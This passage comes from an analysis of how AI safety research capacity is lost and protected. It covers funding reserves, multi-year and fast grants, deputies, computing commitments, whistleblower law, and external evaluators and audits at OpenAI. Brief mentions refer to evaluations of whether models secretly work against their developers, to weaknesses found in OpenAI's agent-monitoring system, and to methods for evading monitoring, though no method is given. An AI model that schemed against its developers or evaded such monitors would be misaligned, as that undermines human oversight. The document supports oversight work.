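The life-science figures also suggest that dissolving a team can remove more capacity than losing its leader. Suppose a leader with ten collaborators leaves AI safety. If each collaborator's output falls by 5% to 8%, the field loses the leader plus the equivalent of half to one researcher. If the employer also moves all ten collaborators to product work, the field loses all eleven people. Real teams may depend more on their leaders than established scientists depend on a coauthor, so the gap may be smaller. Even so, an employer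 can probably save most of the capacity by keeping the team together under a new head.

Recovery may come too slowly to help. In the life sciences, outsiders' papers took about five years to offset the decline among collaborators. By December 2026, about two and a half years had passed since the Superalignment team ended, so it is too early to say whether newcomers have replaced that team's work. People who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years can't count on a five-year recovery.

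AI safety is a young field, which could make renewal easier or harder. Young fields have fewer established researchers who might discourage newcomers. But Azoulay and colleagues (2019) caution that gatekeeping may help a field in its early years, because shared methods and assumptions let researchers build on one another's results. A new field that loses the few people who maintain those methods could split into largely unrelated projects.

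Methods in AI also change fast, so a departure destroys less lasting knowledge than it would in a slower science. Knowing how to inspect a model from 2022 is less useful in 2026, even if the person who knew it stayed. A replacement from another part of machine learning may be more up to date than the person who left. But judgement about which safety problems matter probably ages more slowly.

Access to equipment is a bigger obstacle. Azoulay and colleagues expected insiders to take over more often in sciences that need costly, specialised equipment, and they left open whether their results apply to industrial research. Safety research on frontier models needs such equipment and is done in industry, and the developer that ended a study may also control access to the model.

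None of these studies covers a science in which AI systems do some of the research. Such systems could soften the loss of a colleague by writing code and running experiments that the remaining staff don't have time for. They also leave detailed records of what they tried, including the failures that researchers often don't write down. But an AI system can't take over the trust a donor had in a particular person, or persuade a sceptical engineer to change careers. If AI does more of the routine work, a field may need fewer people to produce the same number of papers and depend even more on the few who choose the questions and recognise wrong answers.

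## Ways to make safety capacity harder to lose

A safety organisation can prepare for losing a funder by saving money or finding more funders, and for losing a leader by training someone else to do the job. These steps don't help a team whose employer decides to close it, so the field also needs skilled people outside the AI companies who can keep some of the work going. Hardly anyone has tested these measures in AI safety, and most of the evidence comes from cases where organisations lacked them.

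### Cash reserves and several funders

A reserve gives a group time to replace a funder before it has to dismiss staff. The amount it needs depends on how much income it could lose and for how long:

months of reserve needed = share of budget lost × months to replace it

Two hypothetical groups each spend $100,000 a month and have $600,000 saved, enough for six months. One funder supplies 80% of the first group's budget, while three funders contribute equally to the second's. In this example, a lost funder takes a year to replace.

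If the first group loses its main funder, it is short by $80,000 a month and runs out of money after seven and a half months. To cover the shortfall for 12 months, it needed a reserve of 9.6 months' spending (0.8 × 12). If the second group loses one funder, it is short by about $33,000 a month and its savings last 18 months. They would last nine months if it lost two funders and six if it lost all three, which is less time than the first group has after losing its main funder.

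The table gives the chance that a group loses more income than its reserve can cover, assuming each funder has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year.

| Why funders withdraw | One main funder | Three equal funders |
|---|---|---|
| For unrelated reasons | 10% | 2.8% |
| Half the risk comes from a crash that hits all of them | 10% | 5.8% |
| All the risk comes from such a crash | 10% | 10% |

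Having three funders removes almost three-quarters of the risk in the first row and none in the last. AI safety is probably somewhere in between, because several of its funders are exposed to AI shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people who know the field how likely frontier developers were to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher. These are guesses, but they are high enough that a group whose donors all hold AI shares should save nearly as much as a group with one donor.

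For the groups in the example, a six-month reserve costs as much as four researchers for a year, at $150,000 each. A group that saved 10% of its income would need five years to build it. A reserve also covers fewer months as a group's costs grow. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. If a group's costs doubled twice in a year, savings that covered twelve months at the start would cover three at the end.

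A reserve also offers little protection if it comes entirely from one donor and that donor turns out to be a fraud. After FTX went bankrupt, its grantees could most easily have handed back the grant money they hadn't yet spent.

### Multi-year and exit grants

Coefficient Giving has begun making very large multi-year grants. Manifund notes that Coefficient Giving's public database omits its 2026 grant to Redwood Research of more than $70 million over two years. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of $36 million in a headline, which is about one year's share of such a grant but may refer to a different award. Kairos received $50 million for two years.

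A two-year grant lets a group offer longer contracts and spend less time raising money. How well it protects the group depends on when the money arrives. A grant paid in full at the start works like a reserve. If the funder pays in instalments, the grant still protects the group if the funder changes its mind, but not if the funder goes bankrupt. The Future Fund's collapse, for example, left people with grants that had been promised but not paid.

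Even a multi-year grant gives a group only a month's notice if the funder decides on renewal in the last month. If the funder instead decides each year whether to add another year, the group always has at least 12 months' warning. The drawback is that the funder loses some freedom to move its money to a better project, which matters because AI research priorities change quickly.

An exit grant is a final payment from a funder that has decided to stop supporting a group. In the example above, the first group needs $960,000 to get through a year without its main funder but has only $600,000. An exit grant of $360,000, or four and a half months of the funder's usual support, would cover the shortfall. Open Philanthropy did something similar on a much larger scale in 2021, when it ended its programme on criminal justice reform. It turned the programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact,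 and gave it about $50 million in initial funding.

Exit grants would have suited the groups that Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024, because Good Ventures still had plenty of money and its withdrawal from some areas proved temporary. They don't help when the funder itself collapses, and a grantee can rely on one only if the funder promised it in the original agreement.

### Fast funding

Fast grants help people who have little or no reserve. Several funders now promise quick decisions, according to Manifund. The decision times in the table are the funders' own figures.

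| Funder or programme | Usual size of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| Falcon Fund, on Manifund's website | $25,000 to $150,000 | About a week |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 12 days on average |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | First answer within 21 days |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, recently longer |
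| Coefficient Giving's capacity-building programme | Not published | Up to 3 months |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers Speculation Grants to applicants who can't wait for its main round. About 40 people, called Speculators, can each approve grants from their own budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. An applicant who receives one is also guaranteed a place in the next main round. The Speculators' combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million.

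Lightcone Commons has a similar arrangement. It invites some people to make immediate grants on their own judgement, and if the next round funds the same project, the first money awarded goes to repaying them. Grantors who choose projects that the evaluators also like can therefore keep giving. The main process is slower. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and Lightcone Commons had published no results by 1 November, though at least one applicant had heard back by then. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, hopes to cut the average wait to two or three weeks in early 2027.

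Both schemes resemble the Future Fund's regranting. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) defends the approach, arguing that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000.

Fast funding is also too small to rescue a large organisation. One Speculator's whole budget would fund Redwood for about five days. All the Speculators' budgets combined could fund it for seven months, but that would leave nothing for anyone else. Much of the money for both Speculation Grants and Lightcone Commons comes from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, so a fall in their wealth could reduce emergency funding just when more people needed it.

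### Deputies, written methods and publication

A deputy can take over a leader's work only if they have already done some of it. That means meeting the donors, sitting in on hiring decisions and choosing some of the research questions. A group can test this by having the leader take a month off and noting which work stops.

Two funders show the difference this might make. Coefficient Giving has a deputy director for its work on global catastrophic risks, George Rosenfeld, who helped lead a project in 2026 to speed up its grantmaking. At Schmidt Sciences, Michael Belinsky led the AI safety programme and directed the institute it belongs to, until he left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had named no successor on its website. Manifund reports that it had also announced no awards from two calls for proposals that it had planned to decide by the end of the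 summer. Applicants to both calls were still waiting, though the delay may have causes other than Belinsky's departure.

A deputy protects a team if its leader resigns, falls ill or burns out, which happens more often than dissolution. But a deputy would not have saved OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had two leaders and a possible successor when the company dispersed it.

Written records of a team's methods help the researchers who later take over its work, particularly if they describe what failed. Suppose ten researchers each spend 5% of their time on such records, which adds up to half a year of one person's work each year. If one researcher leaves every year and good notes save the replacement three months, the records save only half the time they take to write. But if the whole team leaves at once and the employer later hires ten replacements, the same notes save them two and a half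 years of work in total. Detailed records are therefore most useful for a team that has some real chance of breaking up, provided the employer lets the new team read them.

Publishing safety research lets others continue it without depending on the employer. Other researchers could continue the weak-to-strong experiments because OpenAI had released the paper and code. A company has good reasons not to publish some safety research, such as a method for evading its own monitoring. It has much less reason to withhold a negative result or a general method for measuring deception. The company and a team could agree in advance which kinds of work it will publish.

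### Computing promises with an amount and a date

OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but the wording could be read in at least four ways. Outsiders or the team could check such a promise if the company specified the number of hours on a named type of chip, the date they become available each quarter, which team controls them, and whether unused hours carry over. The company's board could then ask each quarter what share of the promised hours had been delivered.

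In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund. This is more specific than OpenAI's promise because it gives an amount and a period. But computing prices change quickly, so how much research it pays for depends on whose prices Nvidia uses and from which year. Spread evenly, it would be $50 million a year. If most of it came in 2031, it would do little for researchers worried about the next two years.

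If a company promises its safety team a fixed allotment of chips, some may sit idle while other teams wait. Lending out the unused hours would reduce this waste, provided the safety team could reclaim them at short notice. No frontier developer is known to have made a promise this specific, so it is unknown whether a company would keep one during a chip shortage. But a manager who broke such a promise would at least find it harder to deny.

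### Protection for staff who raise concerns

People who expect to lose their jobs or shares for criticising their employer tend to keep quiet or leave, and either way the company loses some of its safety capacity. A company can reduce this risk at almost no cost by dropping contracts that punish criticism, as OpenAI did in 2024 after the press reported on them.

The law also gives some protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or some people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The law does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so it may have been little help to the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, at least two of them in disputes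 over contact with outside organisations.

Written rules about such contact would partly fill this gap. OpenAI's agreements with evaluators now identify which employees may discuss confidential matters with the evaluators. Those employees have clearer permission than the dismissed researchers had, but other employees have a reason to avoid discussing these matters.

Staff may also need a lawyer before they speak, and private donors can pay for one. The foundation behind the GTR AI Safety Fund has supported The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit. There is no good evidence yet that any of these protections keeps people in safety jobs longer. They could even cause more public disputes in the short run, because more people would dare to start one.

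### Evaluators inside OpenAI

If a company dissolves its safety team, outside researchers who know its systems can still look for problems, but only if the company gives them access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access to models, limited information and little time.

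Even a brief outside review can find flaws that a company with far more staff has missed. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, for a total of about six weeks of one person's work. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

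In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase.

| Organisation | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a second assessment was still under discussion |
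| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of alignment after training are good enough | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by ITPro, the evaluators can see unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on the task. But they have no access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's researchers can freely discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has approved, although they can ask it to approve others. OpenAI can also withhold information for technical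 or security reasons, or to protect intellectual property, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

The rules on publication have improved since the summer. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the July review, OpenAI could remove sensitive material, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it cannot request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

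One rule could still keep important findings out of the reports. If Apollo learns something by talking to an employee, it can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which would warn readers that information was missing but not tell them what it was.

Critics mostly welcomed the agreements but said they fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected to the narrow scope and the limits on talking to staff, because employees "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI replied that no standards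 exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The dispute grew in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither of them publicly identified a request OpenAI had refused. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

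The critics are right about the present terms, though Chen may be right that more access will follow. An employee's access usually isn't limited to six weeks or one training run. The assessments are also small. Apollo's six people will do two person-years of work in total, which the 25 people left on the Superalignment team in May 2024 could have done in a month. The assessors can report a dangerous tendency, but OpenAI doesn't have to change a model's design in response.

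### Audits that a company can't cancel

OpenAI can decline to renew any of the four agreements. From 2028, Illinois law SB 315 will require frontier developers to have yearly independent audits. A regular legal requirement lets auditors hire permanent staff, because they know there will be work the following year. It also prevents a developer from ending the audits after a bad report, though the developer may still choose a more lenient auditor unless the state sets standards for who qualifies.

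AVERI, the nonprofit that Miles Brundage started after leaving OpenAI, supported the bill. Its audit plan has four levels of assurance and depends on deep, secure access to information that companies don't publish, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Laws don't always settle how much access an auditor should get. Charnock and colleagues criticise the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI because it calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice.

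There is already a precedent for assessing a whole company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for new releases. The companies chose to take part and approved which private information METR could publish.

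The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting frontier developers to inspect one another under independent supervision. Developers know best what to look for, but they have commercial secrets to protect and may be reluctant to criticise a rival that will soon inspect them.

Audits require experienced people as well as money. The field has few such people, so some will have to leave research to become auditors. An annual audit may also become mere document checking. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't influence a company's decisions. This applies equally to audits required by law.

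### Reserves when time may be short

The main objection to reserves is that a group can't spend the money it sets aside on research now. Many employees of frontier developers increasingly expect AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. If they are right, a group still building its reserves in 2028 may have missed the period when its work mattered most.

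A simple comparison shows what the decision depends on. Count a dollar of research today as worth 1. Then:

value of a saved dollar = p × v + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the chance of a funding shock, and v is what a saved dollar is worth if the shock comes, when it might keep a trained team together. If there is no shock, the group spends the dollar later, when it is worth d. Saving is better than spending now if the total is above 1. The table gives the smallest v for which saving is better.

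| Chance of a shock | Later work worth 90% as much (d = 0.9) | Later work worth half as much (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 2.2 |

A dollar that keeps an experienced team together could easily be worth twice as much as an ordinary dollar of research, but five and a half times as much is harder to believe. So a typical group should spend the money if the critical period is near and the risk of a shock is 10%, but save it if the critical period is further off or the group's main funder looks unreliable.

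The timing of the shock matters too. A funder can fail for reasons unrelated to AI, while AI progress continues. FTX went bankrupt 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the field lost its second-largest donor just as public interest in AI surged. By contrast, one commenter on Chen's questions suggested that a crash in AI companies might not be so bad for safety, because funding would be worth much less in that world. If AI progress stalled, the field would also have more time to recover.

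Holding reserves also delays less research than the objection assumes if donors already have more money than they can give away. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but have too few advisers to find and check projects. Moving six months' budget from such a donor's account to a trusted group delays no research. If the donor sells AI shares to fund the reserve, that money is also protected from a crash in their price.

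Even for people who expect the critical period soon, reserves are worth holding in two cases: when the money would otherwise sit with a donor, and when a group would be very hard to rebuild and has only one funder, which nobody could quickly replace. Redwood meets the second condition, but a two-person project that could get $20,000 from BlueDot within a week does not, and should spend what it has.
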